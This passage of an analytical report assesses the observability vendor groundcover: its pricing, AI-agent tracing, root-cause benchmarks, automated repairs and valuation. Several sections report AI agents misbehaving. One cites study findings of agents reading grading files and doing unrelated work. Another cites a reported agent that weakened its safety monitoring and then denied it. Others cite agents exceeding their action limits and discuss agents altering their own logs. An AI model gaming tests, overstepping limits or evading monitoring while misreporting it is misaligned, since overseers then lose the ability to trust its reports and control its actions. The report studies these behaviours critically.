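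groundcover charges per host, so it earns the same whether a host produces one gigabyte of data a day or a hundred, and it has no reason to discourage customers from collecting data. It also doesn't pay to store that data. If its software used twice as much storage as necessary, the customer would pay for the excess. groundcover would lose revenue only if customers noticed and left, so it has less incentive to be efficient than a vendor that pays for its own storage.

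Pricing per host can also leave gaps in monitoring. groundcover tells customers they can choose which hosts to cover, so a company trying to save money might leave the sensor off its test machines or quietest servers. This would save $35 a month per machine, but if one of them later caused a fault, the company would have no sensor data from it.

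## What can it record of AI models and agents?

Companies often want to keep the full text of every prompt and answer from their AI applications. Because groundcover charges by the host, doing so doesn't raise its licence fee. The sensor can record calls to three major AI providers without changes to the customer's code. But it can't reliably show how the steps of an agent's work are connected, so developers still have to add instrumentation for that.

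### Successful calls with wrong answers

An ordinary program usually fails with an error code or a long delay, but an AI model can give a wrong answer in the normal time and format. As groundcover's *AI Agent Observability* (2026) puts it, an agent's run "can look successful while it is doing the wrong work". Suppose the shop from the earlier examples has an agent that handles refunds. The customer with order 88213 bought a lamp for $40 and a cable for $25, and she writes that the cable never arrived. The agent looks up the order, refunds the full $65 and sends a polite reply. Every request completes without an error, even though the agent should have refunded only $25.

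An engineer can find a mistake like this only by reading the text. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that traces of ordinary services mostly record calls in formats that developers set in advance. An agent's trace must also include the inputs and outputs that the model generates at each step.

An agent session can involve many steps. In The New Stack's *Groundcover eyes visibility gap in agentic AI monitoring by targeting multi-step workflows* (2026), Orr Benjamin, groundcover's head of product, contrasted a request that passes through 20 services with a two-hour agent session of 50,000 tool calls. That is about seven tool calls a second, which would take many agents working at once and is probably an extreme case. But even a few hundred steps are too many to read one by one.

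Cost is harder to track too. AI providers usually charge by the token, so one successful request may cost a hundred times as much as another to the same model, and the number of requests is a poor guide to the bill.

### What the sensor records

The sensor detects calls to OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock from any program on a monitored host. It captures the model, tokens, cost, latency, prompt and response, according to *AI Observability*, the overview page in groundcover's documentation. An older page, *LLM Observability*, also lists the model's settings and the finish reason, which can show that an answer was cut off at a length limit.

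By default the platform stores all of these calls, so the "zero sampling" claim is accurate for them, though not for ordinary traces. Recording them should also barely slow the application, because a model often takes a second or more to respond, far longer than the delay added by the sensor's probes.

Storing AI calls next to data about the machines is also useful. In Benjamin's example, a node runs short of memory, which slows a service and makes it retry its requests, and token costs jump. A tool that monitored only the AI calls would show the extra spending but not its cause.

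groundcover's *Privacy Controls* explains that calls to other providers, including Cohere and Google's Gemini, appear as regular web requests, as do calls to models that a company hosts itself. These calls presumably fall under the ordinary sampling rules, so a company that runs its own models gets much less from the sensor unless it adds instrumentation.

### One refund in five steps

The refund takes three model calls and two tool calls. All the figures are made up.

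| Step | Starts at | Lasts | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks for the order | 0 ms | 1,100 ms | 1,200 | 60 |
| Tool looks up the order | 1,110 ms | 30 ms | | |
| Model asks for a $65 refund | 1,150 ms | 1,300 ms | 1,600 | 80 |
| Tool issues the refund | 2,460 ms | 340 ms | | |
| Model writes the reply | 2,810 ms | 1,700 ms | 1,800 | 150 |

The input grows because the program sends the whole conversation again each time, along with the latest tool result. If input costs $3 per million tokens and output costs $15, the task costs

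(4,600 × $3 + 290 × $15) ÷ 1,000,000 = 1.8 cents.

Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed and kept in a cache. Of the 4,600 input tokens, 2,800 are repeats. If those are charged at a tenth of the normal price, the task costs 1.1 cents, ignoring any surcharge for putting text into the cache. A tool that priced every input token at the full rate would overstate the cost by about 70%. groundcover counts cached tokens separately, according to APMdigest's *groundcover Expands AI Observability to Support Agentic Workflows in Google Cloud*.

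The two levels of recording would show the following:

| | Sensor alone | With OpenTelemetry instrumentation |
|---|---|---|
| Three model calls | model, tokens, cost, latency, prompt, response | the same, plus the agent's name and a conversation ID |
| Order lookup | a database query, possibly discarded | a tool call with its arguments and result |
| Refund | a web request, possibly discarded | a tool call with its arguments and result |
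| Whole task | separate records | one trace with all five steps |

The sensor's data is nearly enough for a task this short, and an engineer who had nothing else could still find the mistake. Searching the prompts for 88213 would lead her to the second model call, which has the order details in its prompt and the request for a $65 refund in its response.

The sensor becomes less useful as agents get more complicated. Some providers can store the conversation themselves, in which case the program sends only the new messages and each recorded prompt is incomplete. A tool may also run without any network exchange for the sensor to record. If one program runs 200 conversations at once, the engineer has to work out which model calls belong together.

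A company can use both levels. The same model call may then appear twice, but groundcover leaves the sensor's copy out of the cost and token totals.

### Instrumenting an agent

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give this data standard names so that different tools can read it. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains that each agent run, model call and tool call becomes a span, while token use and duration become metrics. According to groundcover's setup page, also called *AI Observability*, a span needs only one field, the operation name, to appear on groundcover's AI page. The setup page strongly recommends adding the provider and the model. Developers can also add the agent's name, a conversation ID and the messages.

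The conventions have gone through three generations, and most software still produces the oldest. groundcover translates all three into the current one, so customers don't have to update everything at once.

Adding the instrumentation can take very little work. For beginners, groundcover suggests Traceloop, a package that covers several popular agent frameworks once a developer installs it and adds a few lines at the start of the program. But somebody still has to remember to do this for each new agent.

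Instrumentation doesn't always produce a single trace either. In *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, five instrumented agents each write to their own log, so an engineer must join the logs to follow a request from one agent to another. Requests should become easier to follow through tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. According to AAIF's *Agent Observability*, the July 2026 version of MCP standardizes the names of the fields that carry trace information, so a tool call on another server can join the agent's trace.

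A complete trace still doesn't show whether the agent did the right thing. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026), a paper on coding agents, notes that tracing systems don't by default link a run to its eventual outcome. The refund trace would record a $65 payment, but no field would mark the payment as wrong.

### What groundcover promised in 2025

groundcover (2025) announced AI monitoring that August with much broader claims. Customers would be able to monitor "every LLM request and response, tool call, and session flow" without modifying their code, and to learn how agents choose their tools. By March 2026, groundcover's *What's New* (2026) was telling customers to add OpenTelemetry instrumentation for more detail on reasoning chains, tool calls and the flow of work between them.

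groundcover's documentation is a better guide to what a customer will get than its marketing, which is partly out of date. The product page, *AI Observability*, offers "true LLM and agent observability out of the box" with no instrumentation.

The promise to reveal an agent's "reasoning path" is doubtful even with instrumentation, because some AI providers return the model's reasoning in encrypted form (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, *AgentSpy*, 2026). The sensor gets around TLS encryption, but this encryption is separate, so the sensor would copy text that the customer can't read. An engineer could then see the model's input and output but would have to guess its reasoning.

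The list of supported providers is also unclear. In April 2026 groundcover announced automatic recording for Google's Vertex AI, with "zero instrumentation", but its documentation lists only OpenAI, Anthropic and Bedrock as providers the sensor detects. Vertex AI hosts other companies' models as well as Gemini, so the sensor may recognise some of them. Similarly, APMdigest's *groundcover Adds Support for Amazon Bedrock and Bedrock AgentCore* promises a view of the "decision paths" of agents on AgentCore, AWS's service for running them, but describes only the recording of Bedrock model calls as available immediately.

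### Claude Code and Codex

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have separate integrations, because developers often run them on their own computers, where there is no sensor. groundcover's *AI Tools Observability* explains that Codex sends logs and Claude Code sends logs and metrics. Neither sends AI traces, so their data doesn't appear on the AI page with other agents.

The data is still enough to manage costs and spot problems. These agents report data including token use, the time each turn takes, tool calls and users' approvals, according to AWS's *Coding Agent Insights*, which describes a competing set of dashboards. But standard AI traces don't share a session identity across tools by default, according to *Tracing the Messy Middle*. A manager would need custom instrumentation to compare one developer's work across Claude Code and another coding agent.

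### Is telemetry doubling every few months?

There seems to be no independent measurement to check groundcover's claim against. In its funding release, groundcover attributes the doubling to cloud software in general and says AI is speeding it up.

Azulay told Techzine that one AI request could generate dozens or even hundreds of telemetry events, which would add up to billions a month. That is plausible for a large company, since at 100 events per request, ten million requests a month, or about four a second, would produce a billion events. But these figures don't show how fast the amount of data is growing.

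AI data could grow faster than the number of tasks, because each prompt in a conversation is longer than the last. Suppose the first prompt has 1,000 tokens and every step adds 500. The total input is then

- 32,500 tokens for a task with 10 steps
- 2,575,000 tokens for a task with 100 steps

So ten times as many steps produce 79 times as much text, although a database can compress much of the repetition. If companies give agents longer and longer tasks, the agents' data could well double every few months.

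For most companies this would still be a small part of the total. The refund used 4,890 tokens, or about 20 kilobytes of text. A shop with 100,000 such conversations a day would record 2 gigabytes of text, compared with 432 gigabytes from the busy service in the earlier sampling example. If the AI data doubled every four months and the rest stayed the same, it would take more than two and a half years to match that service's volume. groundcover's documentation describes AI calls as "low-volume compared to typical service traffic".

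The claim of doubling every few months is probably wrong for most companies, though it may be true for a few that use agents very heavily.

### What an agent does and what it reports

Benjamin told The New Stack that the kernel is a better place to monitor agents because kernel data shows what an agent is doing, rather than what the application reports. He said that if an agent can alter its own logs, monitoring that relies on them is only as trustworthy as the agent.

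A study by Bühler and colleagues supports the general idea. They ran Codex on 77 tasks with three models, three times each, and recorded every program the agent started, every file it opened and every host it contacted, including those used by its helper programs. The agent's own log had much less detail. In one run, it showed a single action to look up seven titles, while the system's record showed 35 connections to Crossref, a database of academic publications.

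The fuller record also showed behaviour that ordinary tests missed. Among the tasks where all three runs passed their tests, the agent did something unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the files used for grading in 7%. The monitoring did not significantly affect running time.

An agent's account of its own actions can also be false. ABC News reported that in October 2026 OpenAI described an agent that had weakened its safety monitoring and then denied doing so.

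groundcover offers only part of this independence. The information that it lists for AI calls doesn't include the files an agent opened or the commands it ran, which made up much of the record in *AgentSpy*. The default rules also discard most normal web requests and database queries, so a company that wants a full record of its agents' network activity should turn on forced sampling for the pods that run them.

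A bigger weakness in Benjamin's argument is that groundcover gets its full picture of an agent from OpenTelemetry spans, which the agent's own program sends. He warns about exactly this kind of data. ARMO, a security vendor, groups even groundcover's kernel-level AI data with sources that depend on the monitored program's cooperation. That classification seems too harsh for the kernel-level data, because the sensor reads the messages without the program's help, but it is fair for the spans.

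The two records are more reliable together. If the agent's spans show one refund but the sensor shows two requests to the payment service, an engineer knows to investigate.

### Linking actions to model calls

Several research tools use eBPF to record more of an agent's actions than groundcover describes, and two of them also work out which model call led to which action. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, use uprobes to read messages to and from the model, and also record the programs, files and connections that the agent uses. Their tool links an action to a model's response with three clues:

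- The agent, or a program it started, performed the action.
- The action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response.
- The response mentions the same file, address or command.

A second AI model then checks the combined record for problems. In one test, it detected that an agent kept repeating the same failed web search.

Timing is a weak clue if the effect comes much later, for example when the agent saves a file that another program opens the next day. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels each model interaction inside the kernel. When the agent writes a file, the file keeps the label, and any program that later opens it gets the label too. The researchers haven't measured how often the labels are wrong, and warn that the labels could spread too widely.

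*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that also follows data through files but doesn't read prompts. The tool can show that a file came from an agent, but not which instruction led to it.

| Tool | Reads model calls? | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | yes | 0.4% to 4.9% |
| AgentLoupe | yes | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | no | 0.2% to 3.5% |

These figures come from each tool's developers, who used different tasks. But Bao and colleagues, who were promoting a rival tool, also tested AgentSight on their own machine and measured an overhead of 1.7% to 4.5%. They had no reason to understate it, so AgentSight's low overhead is fairly believable, at least for one coding agent on an otherwise mostly idle machine.

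Recording everything on a busy server would be harder. According to *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026), monitoring a large set of system calls produces large logs and loses a considerable part of them. AgentSight collected 521 events in one short test and merged them into 37. Still, these tools suggest that, without instrumentation, a sensor could reconstruct more of an agent's work than groundcover's currently does.

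### Who can read the prompts?

By default, groundcover stores the full text of prompts and responses, so the shop's engineers could read whatever customers typed to the refund agent. *Privacy Controls* describes two ways to prevent this.

The first is a rule that discards all AI spans before storage, whether they come from the sensor or from instrumentation. groundcover calls this a hard guarantee, but it doesn't cover providers that the sensor fails to recognise. A company that uses Gemini, for instance, has to add a rule with the provider's web address.

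The second rule keeps the cost, tokens and latency and removes the text. groundcover describes it as "best-effort", because it may leave in tool-call arguments and error messages that repeat the user's input. In the refund example, those arguments might include the customer's name. Developers can keep text out of instrumented spans more reliably by turning off its collection in the program. Neither rule affects data already in storage, so it is best to choose one before the agent starts talking to customers.

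Prompts can also leave the customer's cloud account. An optional feature called Semantic Intelligence sends conversations to the account's default AI provider, which identifies what users wanted and how it turned out. *Privacy Controls* says of AI data that "nothing is sent to external services", but this isn't true for a customer that turns the feature on and uses an outside provider. Another article on the company's website, *AI Observability*, does say that BYOC "isn't an airgap".

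The feature addresses a hard problem in monitoring AI. Something has to read the refund conversation to notice that the customer asked for $25 and received $65. A model may miss the mistake, and Bühler and colleagues caution that AI judges can give different verdicts on the same record. Rival products take a similar approach. If a customer uses an AI judge in Grafana, Grafana sends the text that the customer's agents generate to an AI provider for scoring.

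How much privacy a customer gives up depends on which provider Semantic Intelligence uses. If it and the refund agent both use Bedrock, AWS processes the same conversation twice and no new company receives it. If the agent uses OpenAI and Semantic Intelligence's default provider is Google, a second company receives the customer's messages. Before turning the feature on, the shop should check the default provider and what it has told customers about who receives their messages.

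## Can AI agents find and fix faults with this data?

Recording AI applications is one part of groundcover's case to investors. Azulay also argued in his funding post that agents running ordinary software will need complete telemetry.

The argument holds only if agents can find the causes of faults, complete data makes them better at it, and companies can trust them with repairs. In most recent tests, the best agents find the cause 50% to 80% of the time. There is much less evidence that storing every trace would improve those results. Agents also still make too many bad repairs to work unsupervised.

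### Agent Mode

groundcover apparently first released its own assistant as AI Mode, the name in APMdigest's *groundcover AI Mode Released*, and was calling it Agent Mode by late April 2026. An engineer types a question, such as why the checkout service is returning errors. The assistant searches the customer's telemetry and reports a likely cause. Besides logs, metrics and traces, it can search alerts, Kubernetes events such as crashes, and the current state of pods and nodes.

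It can also draft dashboards and alarms and write rules for processing logs, according to groundcover's *Agent Mode*. One suggested prompt is for a rule that discards health-check logs, the routine messages showing that a program is still running.

On AWS, Agent Mode uses Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock in the customer's account. On Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, it uses the equivalent services. groundcover's *Privacy & Security* says that a customer can instead connect directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, and the search results then go to that company. groundcover's *The AI that investigates your stack, from inside it* nevertheless says that with Bedrock, ChatGPT or Claude, "Prompts, logs, traces never leave." Even with Bedrock, AWS may process a request outside the region where the customer's cluster runs, which could matter to a company that has to keep its data in one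 country.

Customers pay for the tokens without any markup, and administrators can set monthly spending limits for the organisation and for each user.

Agent Mode mostly investigates and drafts. Its queries run with the permissions of the engineer who asked, and when its overnight jobs suggest configuration changes, it queues them for human review. None of its listed functions would let it restart a service or undo a release by itself. However, customers can connect it to outside tools, such as the coding tool Cursor, so that it can "take actions on your behalf". They should check what each connection allows.

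In May 2025, groundcover (2025) launched an MCP server that lets outside coding agents query a customer's telemetry too. These agents can write their own queries or ask groundcover's agent to investigate and send back a report. According to groundcover's *MCP Tools Reference*, these investigations can't change alarms or deploy code, but the coding agent that receives the report may have permission to do both.

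The same documentation advises outside agents to verify a report's main conclusions with direct queries "before treating them as confirmed facts". This advice is sensible and much more cautious than Azulay's post.

### How often do agents find the cause?

o11y-bench, described in Grafana Labs' *Introducing o11y-bench* (2026), is probably the closest test to everyday work with Agent Mode. Its 63 tasks have agents query logs, metrics and traces, investigate incidents and repair dashboards in a working copy of Grafana with made-up telemetry. If an agent reports a delay of 2.3 seconds, the grading software can run its own query to check the number.

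Grafana Labs tested 29 versions of various models three times on each task, and ranked them by their average score instead of whether they succeeded at least once. The choice makes a big difference. A model that solves every task 80% of the time would average 80%, but it would succeed at least once in three attempts

1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% of the time.

An engineer cares more about the 80% during an outage. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Repairing dashboards was the hardest kind of task.

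Other benchmarks focus on root-cause analysis, which means finding the original fault behind a failure. In Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), agents examine recorded data from 59 Kubernetes incidents and name the components responsible. An agent scores zero if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of its answers that are correct.

Suppose a faulty network rule stops customers from reaching the shop's website. An agent that names only the rule scores 100%, and one that also names the failing web service scores 50%, although an engineer could use either answer. So the best score of 56% doesn't mean the agent missed the cause in 44% of incidents.

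*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is harder because agents have to repair running systems as well as diagnose them. ("SRE" stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) In 60 of the 86 scenarios in AIOpsLab, an older benchmark, the agent only has to detect or locate a problem, according to *AOI* (2026). SREGym has 90 problems, with added distractions such as unrelated pods that restart. An AI judge marks each diagnosis against nine yes-or-no questions. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the judge agreed with a human expert 95% of the time.

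| Benchmark | What the agent does | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| ITBench-AA, May 2026 | names the causes from recorded data | 47% |
| ITBench-AA, November 2026 | the same | 56% |
| SREGym, May 2026 | diagnoses a fault in a running system | 73% |
| SREGym, May 2026 | repairs it | 79% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the November score on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra used the fewest steps of any model, about 13 per task, but didn't make the top three. Progress has still been fast. *ITBench* (Jha, 2025), which introduced the original version of the benchmark, reported that agents resolved only 11.4% of reliability problems, although those tasks were different.

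In SREGym, the best repair score was higher than the best diagnosis score, perhaps because an agent can sometimes restore a service without fully explaining the failure. The agents did much worse on faults in the operating system or hardware than on application faults. When two faults occurred at once, they often explained only part of the problem. Clark and colleagues used models from early 2026, so the newest ones would probably score higher.

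Agents are also sometimes right for poor reasons. Lyu (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, tested eleven models on 754 cases and checked whether they had collected enough evidence to confirm their answers. On one of the two test applications, GPT-5 named the right cause without enough evidence in 33.1% of cases. No model was right more than 78% of the time on that application, so at least

33.1 ÷ 78 = 42% of GPT-5's correct answers lacked adequate evidence.

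*DataTrace* (2026) notes a similar finding in another benchmark, OpenRCA 2.0. An engineer who sees only the final answer can't tell a lucky guess from a proper investigation. Agent Mode helps because she can open each step and see the query and its raw results, as groundcover's *Getting Started* explains. Agent Mode seems to have no published scores on any of these benchmarks.

Investigations can also be expensive. In May, the leading model on ITBench-AA, Claude Opus 4.7, cost $5.38 per task. A company that ran 20 similar investigations a day would pay

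20 × 30 × $5.38 = $3,228 a month,

nearly as much as the $3,500 licence for 100 hosts in the earlier price comparison. A much smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, cost $0.14 per task, or $84 a month, and scored 37% to Opus's 47%.

### Does more complete data help?

The best test would be to give the same agent the same incidents several times, with all the traces and then with 10% or 1% of them. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. groundcover could run one fairly easily, since its customers can turn sampling off.

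The nearest equivalent removes whole types of telemetry. In *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026), a language model searches logs, metrics and traces for signs of trouble. Removing any one of the three noticeably worsened its results, and removing two worsened them further. This supports Azulay's general point that gaps in the data hurt performance.

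But the biggest loss came from removing metrics, which companies normally keep even when they sample their traces. So the experiment is better evidence for collecting every kind of telemetry than for storing every trace. It also tested whether the model could detect a problem, which is easier than explaining one.

Other experiments kept the data the same but changed how it was arranged or what else the model received. *Root Cause Analysis Method Based on Large Language Models with Residual Connection* (2026) reports that a model found the faulty component 23.75% of the time when it was given logs, metrics and traces directly. When software combined the same three sources in stages, starting with the traces, accuracy rose to 48.25% and the average number of reasoning steps fell from 6.2 to 3.4.

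*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) reports a more careful comparison using OpenRCA, a collection of recorded failures. For each failure, an agent gets half an hour of telemetry and may have to name the faulty component, the cause and the start time to within a minute. Gopal and Krishnan's software selected the unusual measurements once, in advance, and gave GPT-5.2 the same evidence every time.

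They then added rules about which patterns point to which faults. An AI model had written the rules by studying failures in a similar system and their known causes. On a part of the benchmark that it hadn't studied, the results were:

| Rules given to the agent | Failures fully solved |
|---|---|
| none | 14.1% |
| written from the list of faults and metrics alone | 19.2% |
| written by hand with an AI assistant | 24.4% |
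| derived from past failures | 35.9% |

The best rules raised the number of failures solved from 11 to 28, out of 78 in this part of the benchmark, without any extra telemetry. But a company needs a record of past incidents with known causes to derive such rules. Gopal and Krishnan also report that RCAFlow, the strongest earlier system, solved 34% to 47% of failures on the three parts of OpenRCA, but only 10% to 16% without its knowledge base.

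groundcover recognises the value of this kind of knowledge. In June, Azulay (2026), in *Your expertise, running without you*, wrote that most agents "guess at how your systems work" and need the team's own judgment. Customers can give Agent Mode written instructions and "skills", which describe how their team works. For common faults, these may well help more than a complete set of traces.

Complete data matters most for rare faults, such as the wrong charges in the earlier example, because no agent can find a request that the platform discarded. If the fault had instead affected 5% of that service's 3.6 million requests an hour, a 1% sample would have contained about 1,800 examples an hour, more than any agent needs to read.

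A company can also choose an option between random sampling and keeping everything. *UniSage* (2025) warns that reducing logs and traces before diagnosis can separate related pieces of evidence. It proposes analysing the data first and then storing a chosen subset, including some rare but normal requests.

### When an agent misreads a partial record

groundcover's own sampling could mislead an agent, because it favours slow requests. Yet one of the example trace queries in *MCP Tools Reference* asks for each service's 95th-percentile delay, the time within which 95% of requests finish.

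Suppose a shop handles 100,000 checkouts. Of these, 2,000 take 2.3 seconds and the other 98,000 take 0.3 seconds. The true 95th percentile is 0.3 seconds, because 98% of the checkouts are fast. If the platform stores all the slow requests and 1% of the fast ones, it keeps

2,000 slow + 980 fast = 2,980 traces.

About two-thirds of the stored traces are now slow, so their 95th percentile is 2.3 seconds, nearly eight times the true figure. The agent might report that checkout was badly broken when only one customer in 50 had noticed a delay.

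The 1% comes from Azulay's 2023 slide, and the platform may correct its calculations for the traces it discarded. An agent can also avoid the problem by using the sensor's metrics, which count every request. But unless it takes into account that the stored traces are a selection, it may act confidently on a partial picture, as Azulay warns.

### Can an agent have too much data?

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Half an hour of OpenRCA telemetry takes up about 2 gigabytes, according to Gopal and Krishnan. At roughly four characters per token, that is

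2,000,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500 million tokens,

far more than a model can take in. An agent therefore has to search the data in pieces, and it can waste a lot of time doing so. *EviRCA* (2026) calls free exploration of raw telemetry "costly and unstable" and uses ordinary software to extract the evidence first. In Grafana Labs' tests, some agents collected so much information that they ran out of time.

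Longer investigations don't necessarily give better answers. On ITBench-AA, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 steps and scored 46%. Agents that searched too widely tended to list symptoms among the causes.

*The hard part of AI root cause analysis* (Sivko, 2026) shows how well models can do with very little data. Sivko works for Coroot, another observability vendor that uses eBPF. He gave eleven models the same summary of one incident, about 9,800 tokens long, and asked for the cause and a fix. Something had slowed the network between a service and its database, which made the database look like the source of the problem.

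Five models found the cause and gave a complete fix, and four more found the cause but gave an incomplete or untidy answer. The most expensive answer cost about seven cents. This was a single incident, and software that Coroot sells had already put the evidence in the summary, so the test shows only that models can interpret well-chosen data.

groundcover's answer is that an agent can search a complete store of data without reading most of it. Levin (2026), in *From Dashboards to Drivers*, explains that Agent Mode's model turns a question into a query, the database does the analysis, and the model reads a short result. Azulay writes that an agent "feeds on the flood" of telemetry, but Levin, one of groundcover's founding engineers, describes a design that keeps the model out of the flood. Levin's account is much more convincing.

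In his example, an engineer asks whether website errors are related to recent infrastructure changes. The model writes a query that counts failed requests for each service and Kubernetes warnings for each namespace. The database matches the two sets of counts by namespace and returns at most 20 rows.

The result is short, but it only suggests where to look. Suppose the shop's web service shares a namespace with a program that prints nightly reports, and the report program keeps crashing. The query would place those crashes next to the web service's errors, even if the two were unrelated. The query also doesn't check whether the warnings came before the errors. Levin expects the model to interpret the result and decide what to investigate next, so a good answer still depends on the model's judgment.

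The objection about excess data is therefore much stronger against giving a model everything than against storing everything. But the company still has to pay for the storage, and the agent still has to choose the right query. Gopal and Krishnan found that OpenRCA's own agent often left some files unexamined and tended to settle on the first unusual measurement it found. Storing more traces wouldn't have fixed either problem.

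### Letting agents make repairs

A repair can appear to work and still be wrong. An agent might stop the errors by emptying a queue of unpaid orders, or change a setting that reverts at the next restart. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) presents 20 tasks designed to catch such repairs. Agents have an hour to repair a running system. Software then measures errors and delays during three more minutes of traffic. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent has left protected data and unrelated settings alone.

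The best agent passed 64.3% of its attempts. A company that let it handle 20 similar incidents a month could expect about seven failed or unsafe repairs. Real incidents may be easier, because Fu and colleagues chose these tasks to expose weaknesses, but one bad repair to a payment system can cost much more than the original fault.

Fu and colleagues also cite several other tests from 2026:

- In R2Act, 39.5% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair.
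- Coding agents with vague instructions exceeded the limits on their actions in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs.
- In DBA-Bench, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

The gap in DBA-Bench may be smaller with the newest models. But the R2Act result suggests that better telemetry can't solve the whole problem, because an agent can understand a fault and still choose the wrong repair.

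AWS has been cautious with its DevOps Agent, which gained the ability to change customers' systems on 25 August 2026. A human operator must approve every change. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, describes the other safeguards. The customer sets the upper limit on the agent's permissions. When an operator approves a change, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that change. AWS also keeps a list of the changes it supports, and the agent refuses to delete resources even if the operator approves.

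Takayama tried two faults from an AWS demonstration. In the first, he removed a firewall rule so that an application couldn't reach its database. The agent proposed restoring the rule but couldn't, because the change wasn't on AWS's list. In the second, a network route was missing. Takayama pressed "Approve", the agent added the route, and the application recovered. Both faults had simple fixes, so this mainly tested the safeguards.

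The agent's maximum permissions have grown quickly. The first version of the standard permissions, published in June as AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), allowed ten kinds of change. Takayama found that by late August they allowed nearly everything except managing accounts, identities and credentials. The temporary credentials and the approval step therefore now provide most of the protection.

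AWS and Microsoft both require approval. Microsoft says its Azure SRE Agent needs the user's approval for any action, and customers can restrict it to reading data.

Approval is only useful if the operator can judge the proposal. In Sivko's test, a deliberate network delay ran on a schedule. Gemma 4 31B found the cause and proposed removing the delay, but not the schedule that would recreate it. An engineer could approve that fix, see the service recover and stop watching before the fault returned. The engineer would be more likely to notice the mistake if the agent showed its evidence and tested the repair after a restart.

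Some automated changes are safe enough to make without asking for approval each time. Wand's software, for example, chooses from a narrow range of changes that are usually easy to reverse. But an agent repairing a payment service may have hundreds of possible actions, some of them permanent.

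## Does the market support a $500 million valuation?

groundcover can build a good business without agents that repair software unsupervised. To justify $500 million, though, it has to keep growing quickly in a market with much larger competitors. The reported price is in line with other recent prices in the industry if ARR is around $30 million and still rising fast. It looks high if growth is about to slow to the pace of the established vendors.

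### What the price implies

Investors often judge the price of a young software company by its multiple, which is its valuation divided by its ARR. groundcover hasn't published its ARR, but CTech reported that its revenue was in the "tens of millions of dollars", which suggests at least $20 million. The illustrative figures below assume 250 customers that all pay the Enterprise list price of $35 per host per month, or $420 per host per year.

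| ARR | Multiple at $500 million | Average customer pays | Average customer's hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25 | $80,000 | 190 |
| $30 million | 17 | $120,000 | 290 |
| $50 million | 10 | $200,000 | 480 |
| $100 million | 5 | $400,000 | 950 |

The last row is the company's sales target. Big customers probably get discounts, so they would need more hosts than the table shows to produce the same revenue.

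At the list price, a contract worth $1 million a year covers

1,000,000 ÷ 420 = about 2,400 hosts.

That would be a large customer even for Datadog. Datadog's *FQ4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) reported that 48% of the Fortune 500 were customers and that the median one brought in less than $500,000 in annual recurring revenue. If groundcover's seven-figure deals are annual, they are good evidence that big companies will rely on groundcover. But a $1 million deal that covers three years would pay for only about 800 hosts.

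If the $500 million valuation is post-money, the multiple for the business itself is 13 instead of 17 at an ARR of $30 million.

### Datadog, Dynatrace and Elastic

Three of groundcover's competitors are publicly traded, so their revenue multiples can be calculated. *Datadog Stock Crashes 14% Despite an Earnings Beat. Is It a Buy?* (Lange, 2026) gives their market values and growth rates as of 4 November. The revenue figures below are the latest quarter multiplied by four. For Dynatrace and Elastic, the latest quarter is estimated by applying the past year's growth rate to revenue of $494 million and $415 million, respectively, in the same quarter a year earlier.

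| | Market value | Yearly revenue | Multiple | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog | $63.4 billion | $4.8 billion | 13 | 35% |
| Dynatrace | $13.2 billion | $2.3 billion | 5.7 | 17% |
| Elastic | $9.3 billion | $1.9 billion | 4.9 | 15% |
| groundcover, if ARR is $30 million | $0.5 billion | $0.03 billion | 17 | over 200% |

Investors pay more for growth. Datadog is growing about twice as fast as Dynatrace, and its multiple is more than twice as high. On that basis, a multiple of 17 isn't excessive for groundcover, whose ARR has just tripled. Datadog expects its growth to slow to about 25% this quarter. If that rate continued for a year and its market value stayed the same, its multiple would fall to about 10.5. groundcover's ARR would have to grow by a little under 60% in the same year to bring its multiple down to that level at an unchanged valuation.

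But public share prices can change a lot in a short time. Datadog's shares lost 32% in the week to 4 November, so a week earlier the company traded at nearly 20 times the same revenue. The shares had also fallen 19% on 6 August, eight days after groundcover announced its round. Shares in a private company don't trade every day, so a fall like that may show up only when the company next raises money.

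Datadog's size makes the comparison less favourable to groundcover. Datadog has thousands of large customers and reported $251 million of free cash flow (the cash left after running and investing in the business) last quarter. groundcover relies much more on a few big contracts. It also doesn't publish its profit or cash flow, so investors can't tell how much of its growth came from heavy spending on sales.

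### Two billion-dollar acquisitions

Azulay told CTech that there had already been two acquisitions in the industry "worth more than $1 billion". He didn't name them, but he probably meant Chronosphere and Observe. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, announced in November 2025 that it would buy Chronosphere for $3.35 billion. Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, announced its purchase of Observe in January 2026, and press reports put the price at about $1 billion.

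The Chronosphere deal is the more useful comparison because Palo Alto Networks also disclosed Chronosphere's ARR, which was more than $160 million and had at least doubled in a year. The multiple was therefore

3,350 ÷ 160 = about 21.

At that multiple, groundcover would need an ARR of only $24 million to be worth $500 million. It is also growing faster than Chronosphere was, though from a much smaller base.

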